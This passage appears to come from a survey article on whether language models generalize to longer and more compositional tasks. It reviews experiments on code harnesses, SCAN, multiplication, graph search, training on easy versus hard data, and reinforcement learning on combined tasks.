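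The researchers tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without a tool for running code.

| | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 without tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Sol 5.6 with code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

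Guessing the three data bits succeeds once in 220 tries, so without tools both models were close to chance at depth 255. Four of Sol's attempts with code at that depth ended in server errors. If those count as failures, Sol solved 44 of 50, or 88%.

The models may have known the method and still failed without tools, because small errors could quickly add up. On average, half of the known terms in a row are active, so all 32 rows together contain about 240 active terms at depth 15 and about 4,080 at depth 255. A model that evaluated each active term correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get them all right in 79% of problems at depth 15 but only 2% at depth 255. This is only an illustration, since real solvers may not need every row.

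A follow-up experiment with two small Qwen3 reasoning models suggests that running the code is crucial. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve a problem at depth 31 with code, then gave them new examples at depth 32 and disabled the tool. The earlier program and its output were still in the conversation, and the models could revise their answers up to three times. Their accuracy was between 0% and 0.4%, no better than guessing. At depth 31, total token use with and without code differed by at most about 35%, so the models with code did not do better by writing much more.

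Every problem in the experiment supplied the correct earlier terms, so the results don't show whether models can recover a whole circuit. Small error rates per step could add up over a whole circuit, although a model that reused a working program might avoid this. The task is also ideal for code because a short program solves it exactly, which is not true of many real tasks.

### Harnesses when code alone is not enough

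*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) included tasks of this second kind. In one, OOLONG, a model has to sort many short texts into categories and answer questions about the totals. A program can count the labels, but the model has to read each text to label it.

They compared a model on its own with three harnesses. Pi lets a model use a terminal and delegate work to other copies of itself. CodeAct lets it write and run code. A recursive language model, or RLM, combines these abilities. It keeps the long input outside the model's prompt, and the model can write code that splits the input, sends each piece to a fresh copy and merges the answers. Each copy gets only a short, familiar task, even if the whole input is much longer than anything in training.

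The researchers trained Qwen3 30B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the model often scored higher on the short tasks than with one, but it improved less on the long ones. With the RLM, scores on the long tasks rose almost in step with scores on the short ones. CodeAct also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but did poorly on tasks like OOLONG.

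Zhang and colleagues then tried eight other benchmarks, most of them with very long inputs. These are the average scores before any training in the harnesses:

| | On its own | Pi | CodeAct | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 22.6 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30.5 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

The RLM raised the newer model's average by about 16 points and lowered the older model's by about 7. A harness helps only if the model can use it well. Part of the gain comes from handling inputs too long for any model to read at once. One benchmark draws on documents totaling about 456 million tokens, and both models scored zero on it without the RLM.

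Training on the six short tasks raised Qwen3.8's average in the RLM by only 2.4 points, so what it learned carried over weakly to tasks with a different structure. The average rose to 58.5 after training on artificial tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 had designed around methods for solving each benchmark. The texts were new, but the model had practiced the methods, so the higher average is not evidence that it can handle long tasks in general.

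Even that trained model had trouble combining tasks. The researchers selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and put four into each problem, so that solving one revealed the next. If its success on each task were independent, it would solve all four 90% of the time, but it did so only 55.2% of the time. After more training, in which it learned to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, the rate rose to 77.5%. A prompt suggesting this handoff, without the extra training, lowered the rate to 47.2%.

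External memory has limits too. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models that learned to use a memory tool on small problems could solve logic problems with networks of 1,000 nodes. Their ability carried over less well to larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where the answer doubles in length with each added disk.

### Which system a score describes

Shojaee and colleagues defend testing models without tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam. A teacher who asks students to integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model by itself when products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter and internet access.

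Both positions are reasonable because they concern different target tasks. A score without tools describes what a model can do in its own written reasoning, while one with tools describes the model together with its harness. At depth 255, Sol 5.6 succeeds 1% of the time by itself and at least 88% of the time when it can run code. Anyone who deploys it without code execution should expect the lower figure. The higher figure applies only to a coding agent doing work that it can turn into a program.

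The same distinction limits what we can conclude from the earlier complexity curves. GPT-5.5, for example, had no tools when it answered the questions about simple mechanisms. If it could write and run a program like the conventional one that solved them all, its accuracy might hardly fall as complexity increases.

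## Does more training data of the same or lower difficulty close the gap?

Besides building a harness around a model, developers can train the model itself further. The training examples that are easiest to produce are no harder than the ones it already solves. For example, a program can generate millions of three-digit multiplication problems with their answers. These help with eight-digit multiplication only if the model shows easy-to-hard generalization, which means doing better on hard tasks after training only on easier ones.

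### Early evidence from SCAN

Researchers tested this on small networks years before ChatGPT. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands that each have exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping. "Jump around left" means doing this four times, for a total of eight actions. Words such as "twice", "thrice" and "and" build longer commands out of shorter ones.

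They trained recurrent networks, an older type of language network, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Training on a random 4% still gave about 93% accuracy.

When the commands were split by length instead, the best network averaged only 20.8% accuracy on the test set. The training set held all 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions, and the test set held the other 3,920, which take 24 to 48. More training data of the same length could not have helped, because the training set already contained every command that takes up to 22 actions.

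Part of the difficulty was ending each answer at the right point. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct length of each answer, its accuracy rose to 60.2%, but this still varied from 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48. The split also removed some phrases from training altogether. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so neither it nor similar phrases could appear in the shorter training commands. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form, so most of the test required an unfamiliar combination as well as a longer answer.

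The type of network mattered too. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that convolutional networks had near-zero accuracy on the same split, because what they had learned about positions in a sequence did not carry over to sequences longer than those in training.

SCAN shows that a network can train on every short command and still fail on long ones. This is weak evidence about large language models, because their pretraining data already includes many other texts that use words like "twice".

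### Nearly every short multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) ran a similar test on GPT-3, an early large language model. They describe a task by its computation graph, which has a node for every value in the calculation and arrows from each value to the values that depend on it. For 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the next nodes include the written digit 3 and the carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 and adding the 6 gives 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations. Longer numbers produce deeper and wider graphs.

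The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest of which were three digits by three or four digits by two. Its accuracy was almost perfect on held-out problems of these sizes but dropped sharply on larger ones. GPT-4 without this training got 59% of three-by-three-digit problems right.

Training on worked solutions did not help GPT-3 multiply larger numbers either. When Dziri and colleagues trained it on step-by-step multiplications of up to three digits by two digits, it was again nearly perfect on the trained sizes and failed on larger ones. They also continued training long after accuracy had leveled off, because networks sometimes learn a general rule late in training (known as grokking). After 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, GPT-3 was no better at multiplying larger numbers.

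To test whether GPT-3's errors came from the way it splits numbers into tokens, a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, was trained from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems using numbers of up to four digits, with one token per digit. It failed to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, which were well within the trained range. This result provides little evidence about easy-to-hard generalization, because the model had not learned the easy problems.

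Training on every multiplication problem quickly becomes impractical, because adding one digit to each number means 100 times as many problems. Covering every problem up to five digits by five digits would take about 9.1 billion examples. Dziri and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12 million for GPT-3, or $700 million with the steps written out.

Dziri and colleagues think GPT-3 failed on larger products because it matched pieces of calculations it had memorized instead of applying a general method. To test this, they counted how often each value in a model's written calculation, together with everything it depended on, appeared in the training data. These pieces appeared there much more often for questions the model got right than for those it got wrong. The model also gave correct answers after incorrect calculations. For four-by-two-digit products, a size not included in the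 step-by-step training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one error. The researchers suspect that the model had seen many of these products, with their answers, in its original training data.

The evidence for matching is a correlation, and the pieces that appear most often may also be the easiest to compute. The researchers did not have GPT-3's original training data, so they could count pieces only in their own fine-tuning data. They can show that this fine-tuning did not produce a general method, but they cannot show exactly what the model had memorized.

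*Faith and Fate* also offers a theoretical argument that errors must ruin long calculations. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and gets from a wrong value back to the right one with probability at most c. On long tasks, the limit on its success rate then approaches

c / (c + ε).

If recovery almost never happens, this is close to zero, but with ε = 1% and c = 9%, it is 90%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε. That is reasonable for a model that writes an answer straight through but not for a system that checks its work, so the argument does not establish a limit for all language models.

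### Unlimited examples of search

Both of these experiments had a finite number of easy examples. Saparov and colleagues (2024) removed that limit in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* by generating new problems throughout training. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) from scratch, so they knew exactly what each one had seen. The task was to name the next node on a path through a network of one-way links. As in the Deep Reasoning Dataset, lookahead measures how far a solver has to search.

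Researchers trained several models on 883 million examples each, where every example was a network of at most 41 nodes. One model was trained on ordinary random networks, in which the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and larger values are exponentially rarer. Its accuracy was low even at a lookahead of 5, which occurred in its training data. Another was trained on every lookahead up to 20 in equal proportion, using networks designed so that shortcuts would not work, and it was nearly perfect on every test. Both models had the same number of examples, so the difference in accuracy came from the mix of examples.

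A third model, trained on an even mix of lookaheads up to 12, also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none beyond that. To find out why, Saparov and colleagues traced the calculations inside the trained models. For each node, a model stores a set of other nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. The sets can in principle double in size at every layer, so the model's six layers could have covered much longer searches. But the model did not always merge the largest sets available, because its training problems never required it to. The limit near 14 thus seems to come from the training data, not the model's size.

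Even with the well-designed mix, models became less likely to learn the task within 236 million examples as the largest network in the training data grew. On networks of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably need less training. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but models still struggled as the networks grew.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will probably not produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might achieve it. That caveat matters because most of these experiments used models that represented each piece of input with only a few dozen numbers or fewer. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini later handled lookaheads of about 100 before their accuracy collapsed. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from size, reinforcement learning or similar problems in the training data. The training method may also matter.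 *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies search in which the model can't see the whole network and has to discover it by trial and error.

### The dispute over easy training data

Some studies of pretrained language models find easy data much more useful. According to a summary by Kordi and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions in the same field as models trained on hard ones. Easy examples may be enough if fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If the result holds widely, developers may not need to collect many hard examples, which are expensive to write and check.

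Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They sorted each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, using difficulty estimates they had derived from thousands of models' results. They then fine-tuned each of seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and measured how much its accuracy on the other groups changed.

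Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on the next-easiest groups but much worse on those of medium difficulty and above. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BIG-Bench Hard, it made models worse at easy questions than they were before fine-tuning. The pattern varied between benchmarks and models. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved somewhat across difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

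#### How the measure of difficulty changes the answer

Hase and colleagues relied partly on human judgments of difficulty, such as a question's grade level. Kordi and colleagues argue that such labels match difficulty for models so poorly that an "easy" training set may contain many questions that are hard for models, and a "hard" test set may contain many that are easy for them.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people divide the questions into an easy half and a hard half, but models find 40% of the easy half hard and 40% of the hard half easy. Suppose also that training on questions of one difficulty for models improves accuracy only on questions of that difficulty, by 10 points times the share of the training set with that difficulty.

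| Training set | Gain on questions easy for models | Gain on questions hard for models | Gain on the half that people labeled hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled easy | 6 points | 4 points | 4.8 points |
| Labeled hard | 4 points | 6 points | 5.2 points |

The first figure in the last column is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4. Easy data appears to provide 92% of the benefit of hard data, even though the example includes no easy-to-hard generalization.

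Human labels are still the right measure for some purposes. A developer who has school-level questions and wants a model to answer university-level ones needs to know whether training on the school-level questions helps, and why it helps is less important. But an improvement would not show that the model can handle tasks beyond its previous limit.

The size of the difficulty gap also matters. When questions are split into an easy half and a hard half, the two groups are on average 50% of the scale apart, and questions near the boundary are almost equally difficult. The easiest and hardest tenths are on average 90% of the scale apart. Kordi and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues had also seen the benefit of easy data decline once the gap became large enough. The two studies therefore disagree less about nearby difficulty levels than their conclusions suggest.

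#### What the pessimistic result leaves open

Kordi and colleagues used very little training data. Each difficulty group was a tenth of a benchmark's test set, which is about 132 problems for GSM8K and 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Only MMLU-Pro had more than a thousand questions per group. Because they tested only small sets of examples at one difficulty, their results may not hold for a million easy examples.

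The researchers also left the training group out of the tests, so their results do not show how much a model improved on new questions of the same difficulty. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning changed accuracy very little on any of the other groups. The model may have failed to transfer what it learned, or it may have learned almost nothing from the 117 training questions. The tests also capped answers at 256 tokens, which may have cut off longer solutions. The researchers expect larger models to behave the same way but tested none above 14 billion parameters.

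The training method may explain some of the disagreement. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on problems about networks with at most 14 nodes and links combined, then tested them on larger networks. Every method improved accuracy on the larger networks except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues and Dziri and colleagues also used. Even with the better methods, accuracy declined as the networks grew.

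### More examples or more variety

A dataset can also grow by adding new kinds of examples that are no more complex than the old ones. This may help a model with compositional generalization, which means solving new combinations of parts it learned separately. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that this can work in simple networks.

Each of their artificial tasks combines up to K modules, each a fixed piece of a calculation, from a set of M. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M<sup>K</sup>, so a training set soon can't include them all. The researchers trained networks on some combinations and tested them on others. Networks trained on more distinct tasks did better on the unseen ones, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible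 tasks. Larger networks also did better if they had enough training tasks.

When each task combined three of 16 modules, the outputs of large enough networks accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs on unseen combinations. This held for all six ways the researchers specified the task, including in words and through examples.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can represent all the tasks without memorizing each one. The number of neurons it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof does not guarantee that training will find this solution, although it did so in their experiments when the training data met two conditions:

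- every module appears in the training tasks;
- no group of modules appears only apart from the rest.

Modules that appeared unusually often did no harm, but accuracy fell when some modules were very rare.

This is good evidence that a model can interpolate between the combinations it has seen. But the unseen tasks also combined at most K modules, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can handle longer tasks. It resembles SCAN's random split more than its length split.

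In an analogous study of image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the quantity and variety of training data separately. They trained networks to recognize two properties of an image at once, such as the color and identity of a handwritten digit. They then tested the networks on combinations missing from the training data, such as a familiar digit in a color it had never had.

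In one experiment, the training images varied in two properties with three values each, and each value appeared with only one value of the other property. Even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. Training on more of the possible combinations worked much better. Networks trained on fewer than a tenth of them did no better than guessing on unseen combinations, while those trained on more than three quarters exceeded 90% accuracy on most datasets.

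The experiment on quantity was an extreme case. If every 3 in the training images is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can identify the digit from its color alone. More such images can't correct this, because color gives the right answer on all of them. Real training data is rarely so uniform, so extra examples of familiar kinds may help more there. Uselis and colleagues also chose the best version of each network by its results on the test data, which favored the networks.

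Networks pretrained on large image collections did better than networks trained from scratch, but the pretrained networks also improved when they saw more varied combinations. The size of those collections did not guarantee variety. In LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and combinations such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple" are rare or missing.

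Language models also seem to benefit from variety in difficulty. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it toward better ones. Models trained on GSM8K's easy problems learned from them, as did models trained on extremely hard problems, but neither group generally did as well as models trained on a broad mixture. The three sets came from different sources, so they differed in more than difficulty, and the mixture included harder problems than GSM8K. The comparison therefore can't show whether more variety among easy problems alone would have been enough.

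Researchers can't run controlled versions of these experiments on a commercial model without knowing what it was trained on. If such a model fails on a long task, its training data may have lacked one of the parts, or the model may have failed to combine parts it had seen. If it succeeds, it may have generalized from easier tasks or been trained on tasks just as hard. Even with downloadable models, Kordi and colleagues could not rule out that the original training data included some of their test questions.

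## Does training on harder or combined tasks close the gap?

Developers can also train on examples that are longer or that combine several skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on the parts separately. The study used data structures, the standard ways programs store information, such as lists and search trees.

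An atomic task requires one operation. For example, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2 (counting from zero) in the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task requires several operations in a row. If the model must then delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3].

The researchers trained one copy of a model on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks. Both used reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The training structures had 5 to 10 elements, and compound tasks had as many operations as elements. The test structures had up to 30 elements.

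Atomic training often improved accuracy on single operations but did not reliably carry over to sequences. Compound training substantially improved accuracy on sequences and was about as good as atomic training for single operations. This held for Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B when sequences mixed insertions and deletions. Qwen3 4B also took two other tests:

- When sequences contained only insertions, atomic training helped slightly.
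- When the model had to split a list repeatedly, summarize the pieces and merge the summaries, it was nearly perfect on each operation. After atomic training, its accuracy on the whole task still fell quickly to almost zero as lists grew.

Compound training still gave an advantage on tasks longer than those used in training, but accuracy declined as tasks grew, and it fell steeply on the split-and-merge task.

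The experiment's design favors compound training in two ways. Each compound problem contains at least five operations, so models trained on compound problems got several times as much practice in the same number of training steps. On the split-and-merge task, the model also had almost nothing left to learn from atomic problems. Neither advantage changes the practical conclusion that perfecting the individual operations was not enough.

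He and colleagues also prove that high accuracy on single operations guarantees little about long sequences. Let ε be a model's error rate on atomic tasks. Its chance of failing a compound task of T steps is at most

C · ε,

where C measures how poorly the atomic tasks cover the situations that arise during the compound task. C is at least T, and larger if some of those situations are rare in the atomic tasks. Suppose a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list in order, and its only weakness is adding to a list that already holds 19 numbers. It gets 95% of the single insertions right but fails every 20-step task. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every step, it would finish 36% of them.

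In a small pilot with software tools, training Qwen3 4B on 300 requests that needed one function call did not prepare it well for requests that needed several. Training on 300 requests that needed several calls worked for both kinds of request. Training on compound data-structure tasks helped only modestly when a new task required an operation the model had not practiced, such as splitting points in two dimensions.

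### From two functions to deeper combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether practice at combining two steps helps a model combine three or more. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B to apply 25 functions, one at a time and under meaningless names. Each function changes a string of letters. For example, if g reverses a string and f doubles each letter, f(g("abc")) is "ccbbaa". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems with one function, two nested functions or a mix of both. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

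Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on problems combining two functions and near zero on those combining three or more. The model trained on two-function problems solved 64% of new two-function problems, 27% of those with three functions and about 15% of those with four.

Accuracy fell faster with depth than it would have with a constant error rate per function. An accuracy of 64% on two functions implies 80% per function, which would give 51% on three and 41% on four. Some functions lengthen the string, which can make later steps harder and may explain part of the difference.

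The training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made on problems with three functions. Before training, most of its errors came from ignoring part of the problem or misreading the nesting. Afterward, most came from applying a single function incorrectly.

Reinforcement learning was essential to this result. Yuan and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct answers, on the same two-function problems. The resulting model scored only 15% on problems with two functions and never more than 2.6% on those with three. He and colleagues similarly found that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did well on tasks of the lengths used in training but poorly on longer ones.

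On problems with five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the version without it by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. The lead should have shrunk if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find with enough attempts, as some researchers think. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result in an artificial setting where the researchers knew all of the model's earlier training data.

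The skill of combining steps also transferred to another task, Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After practice with nested string functions, it solved 35% of them, but only about 6% of problems with four numbers. A model that had practiced nesting but had not learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

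In an earlier experiment, reported in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a transformer trained on 30 to 100 combinations of five functions was almost perfect on 3,125 new combinations. Training on the functions separately did not achieve this. However, the new combinations were no deeper than those used in training.

### Why some models can't start learning

Later studies agree that a model must first learn the individual skills, but they differ on whether that is enough. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model scored 10% on a zero-shot test after supervised training on combined problems, and 37% after learning the individual skills first and then practicing combinations through reinforcement learning.

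*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five algebra exercises. Models improved if their earlier supervised training had included two-part examples. Models that had learned only the individual exercises did not improve at all, a result the paper describes as "in tension" with those of Yuan and colleagues.

The starting depth may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability s, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

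1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>.

Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, a model with a 3% success rate would get at least one right answer on 39% of problems, but a model with a 0.01% success rate would do so on fewer than one in 600. Their model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts. The models in *Select and Improve* started with problems of three to five parts, where correct answers may have been too rare to learn from.

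Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They trained a small transformer on string problems with only one or two operations, then gave it problems with five. During reinforcement learning, the model never produced a correct answer, so it learned nothing. After a short round of supervised training on five-operation examples, it improved steadily, even though only 77% of those examples had correct answers. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also used Yuan and colleagues' string functions and found that accuracy improved substantially across depths when reinforcement learning followed supervised training on worked combinations.

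### Harder versions, new combinations and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate three ways in which a mathematics problem can go beyond the training data:

- It can be a harder version, such as counting rectangles in a figure with twelve sides after training on eight.
- It can be a new combination, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after practicing divisors of integers and roots of polynomials separately.
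- It can need a new strategy, such as a clever substitution for an equation that the practiced method can't solve.

Qwen2.5 7B was trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test, and its results on harder versions varied widely. Training on levels 1 and 2 of a logic puzzle raised accuracy on level 3 by 53 percentage points, but similar training in geometry added only 8. For greatest common divisors of integers, the same kind of training raised level 3 accuracy from 6% to 10%, and training on levels 1 to 4 left level 5 accuracy unchanged at 3%.

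Accuracy on new combinations of skills usually improved little, even when the model did much better on each skill alone. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and the combination of divisors and polynomial roots gained nothing. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. On one such set, about matrix rank, it fell from 70% to 40%, perhaps because training reinforced a method that did not suit the new problems.

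Yuan and colleagues point out that the OMEGA models practiced skills only separately, so nothing in their training rewarded combining them. This fits the results on atomic and compound tasks. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a counterexample. A model trained on six separate skills for simulating bouncing objects, such as handling gravity or a moving box, then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before.

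The kind of combination may matter. Gravity and a moving box are both present throughout a simulation, whereas in a chain of list operations each result becomes the input to the next step. But OMEGA also excluded simple chains and still found little transfer, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

*RL Grokking Recipe* reports results consistent with OMEGA's on the other two kinds of problem. Accuracy was 70% to 85% at the trained difficulty, 50% to 75% one level up, 15% to 50% two levels up and below 10% at the hardest level. It stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different motion.

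The arrangement of steps also affects what a model learns. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and found that they generalized to problems with more numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation. The models first learned calculations that divide the work evenly between two parts, and they continued to struggle with some lopsided ones of the same depth.

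### Everyday instructions that combine skills

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, applied the idea to ordinary requests. They labeled existing instructions with the skills each needs and grouped skills that often occur together into a tree, or taxonomy. A program then chose varied but related combinations of skills, and a language model such as GPT-4.1 wrote an example for each.

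They compared 4,000 of these examples with Alpaca, a 2023 set of 52,000 mostly simpler instructions, and with 4,000 examples that combined skills at random. The table gives scores on WildBench, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades answers to complex user requests. Scores can be negative. "Tuned" models had learned to follow instructions before this training.

| Model | No added training | 52,000 simpler examples | 4,000 random combinations | 4,000 taxonomy examples |
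|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.7 | −3.8 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 45.4 | −11.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.7 | −6.1 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 34.2 | 5.0 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | −22.7 | −14.0 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 28.6 | −14.8 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

Training on the 4,000 taxonomy examples beat training on the 52,000 simpler ones in every row, but it raised the tuned models' scores by only 0.3 to 2.1 points compared with no added training. On MT-Bench, another instruction-following benchmark, it lowered the tuned Mistral model's score from 6.63 to 6.23.

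The comparison with Alpaca also does not separate complexity from writing quality. Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments suggests that quality may account for much of the difference. A model trained on 4,000 single-skill examples scored −22.8. Adding 500 two-skill examples raised this to 23.9, while adding 500 six-skill examples instead raised it to 27.2. If complexity were the main cause, going from two skills to six should have raised the score more. The 500 combined examples may simply have taught the model to write the kind of answer GPT-4o prefers.

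*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. It compared reinforcement learning on these pairs with reinforcement learning on the original problems, then tested the models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after training on pairs and 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%. Training on pairs therefore helped with chains of three, but this test did not include longer chains.

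### Models that write their own harder examples

Models can also supply the harder examples themselves. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues repeatedly trained transformers on the models' own solutions to slightly harder problems. According to a summary by Shin and colleagues, this can extend a model's range on algorithmic tasks, but errors in these solutions can spread from one round to the next.

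Shin and colleagues try to reduce these errors by building each harder solution from easier ones. In a route-finding task, for example, a small transformer finds a route through each of two rooms, and a program joins the routes through a corridor to make a two-room training example. The model trains on the result, and the next round adds another room. On three artificial tasks, this method let the model answer accurately well beyond its initial range. When the model instead trained on its own direct answers to the harder problems, it made little or no progress on routes and addition.

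The method can fail in three ways. First, the model may be too weak at the start. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that initially solved 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. If errors in separate rooms are independent, about 99% of the first model's two-room examples would be correct in the first round, compared with 64% of the second model's.

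Joining correct parts can also give a wrong answer. To add 1160 and 2245, a program might add 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then join 33 and 105 into 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 has to carry over to the 33. Training on unfiltered examples of this kind made the model worse after some early gains. When the researchers removed them, the model kept improving and could still solve sums that needed such carries.

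Finally, correct training examples may leave out something the harder task requires. In one task, a model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Its training examples were made by joining two strings and taking the longer of their two runs as the answer, so the answer was never longer than both. Overall accuracy was high, which hid the failure caused by this gap in the training data. When a run crossed the join and was at least three symbols longer than any run in the separate strings, accuracy fell to almost zero.

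Shin and colleagues found the same problem in a more practical task, writing chains of text-processing commands. They trained Qwen3.5 2B on chains of two to four commands, and it also improved on chains of five and six. Across all these lengths, it got 88% right when every command had appeared in the training chains, but only 46% when none had, even though it had practiced each command by itself.

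### Whether the limit moves or disappears

Training on combined tasks often carries over to somewhat more complex ones, but two studies suggest that the model then just fails at a higher level of complexity than before, and hasn't learned a method that works at any length. In Yuan and colleagues' results, accuracy fell from 64% at the trained depth to about 15% two levels deeper. In search experiments by Saparov and colleagues, a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 14 but nothing beyond.

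Small errors add up even in a model that has learned a fully general method, so a decline in performance with length doesn't show whether a model has learned one. He et al. trained on one range of lengths, so their declining curves are compatible with either possibility.

A better test would train copies of the same model on tasks of up to 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, with the same total amount of practice. Researchers would then measure each copy's horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. These invented figures show what the two possibilities would look like:

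| Longest training task | Horizon if the limit only moves | Horizon if the limit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| 10 steps | 20 | 693 |
| 20 steps | 40 | 693 |
| 40 steps | 80 | 693 |

In the middle column, doubling the length of the training tasks doubles the horizon, so developers would always need longer examples. In the last column, the model learns a general method once the training tasks reach somewhere between 5 and 10 steps. After that, only its step accuracy of 99.9% limits the horizon, and longer training tasks don't extend it. Step accuracy should also differ between the two cases, dropping just past the length of the longest training task if the limit has only moved and staying level if it has disappeared.

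None of the experiments above includes this full comparison. Until one does, it is safer to assume that training moves the limit without removing it, often by only a level or two. The self-improvement results suggest that developers can sometimes keep moving it by repeating the process. That may be enough if they can move the limit past the tasks people want done.

### What harder examples cost

Harder examples take the least effort to produce when a program can write the problem and check the answer, as in the data-structure tasks, but building the programs still takes work. OMEGA needed 40 problem generators, and some of its geometry answers required image-processing software to count shapes.

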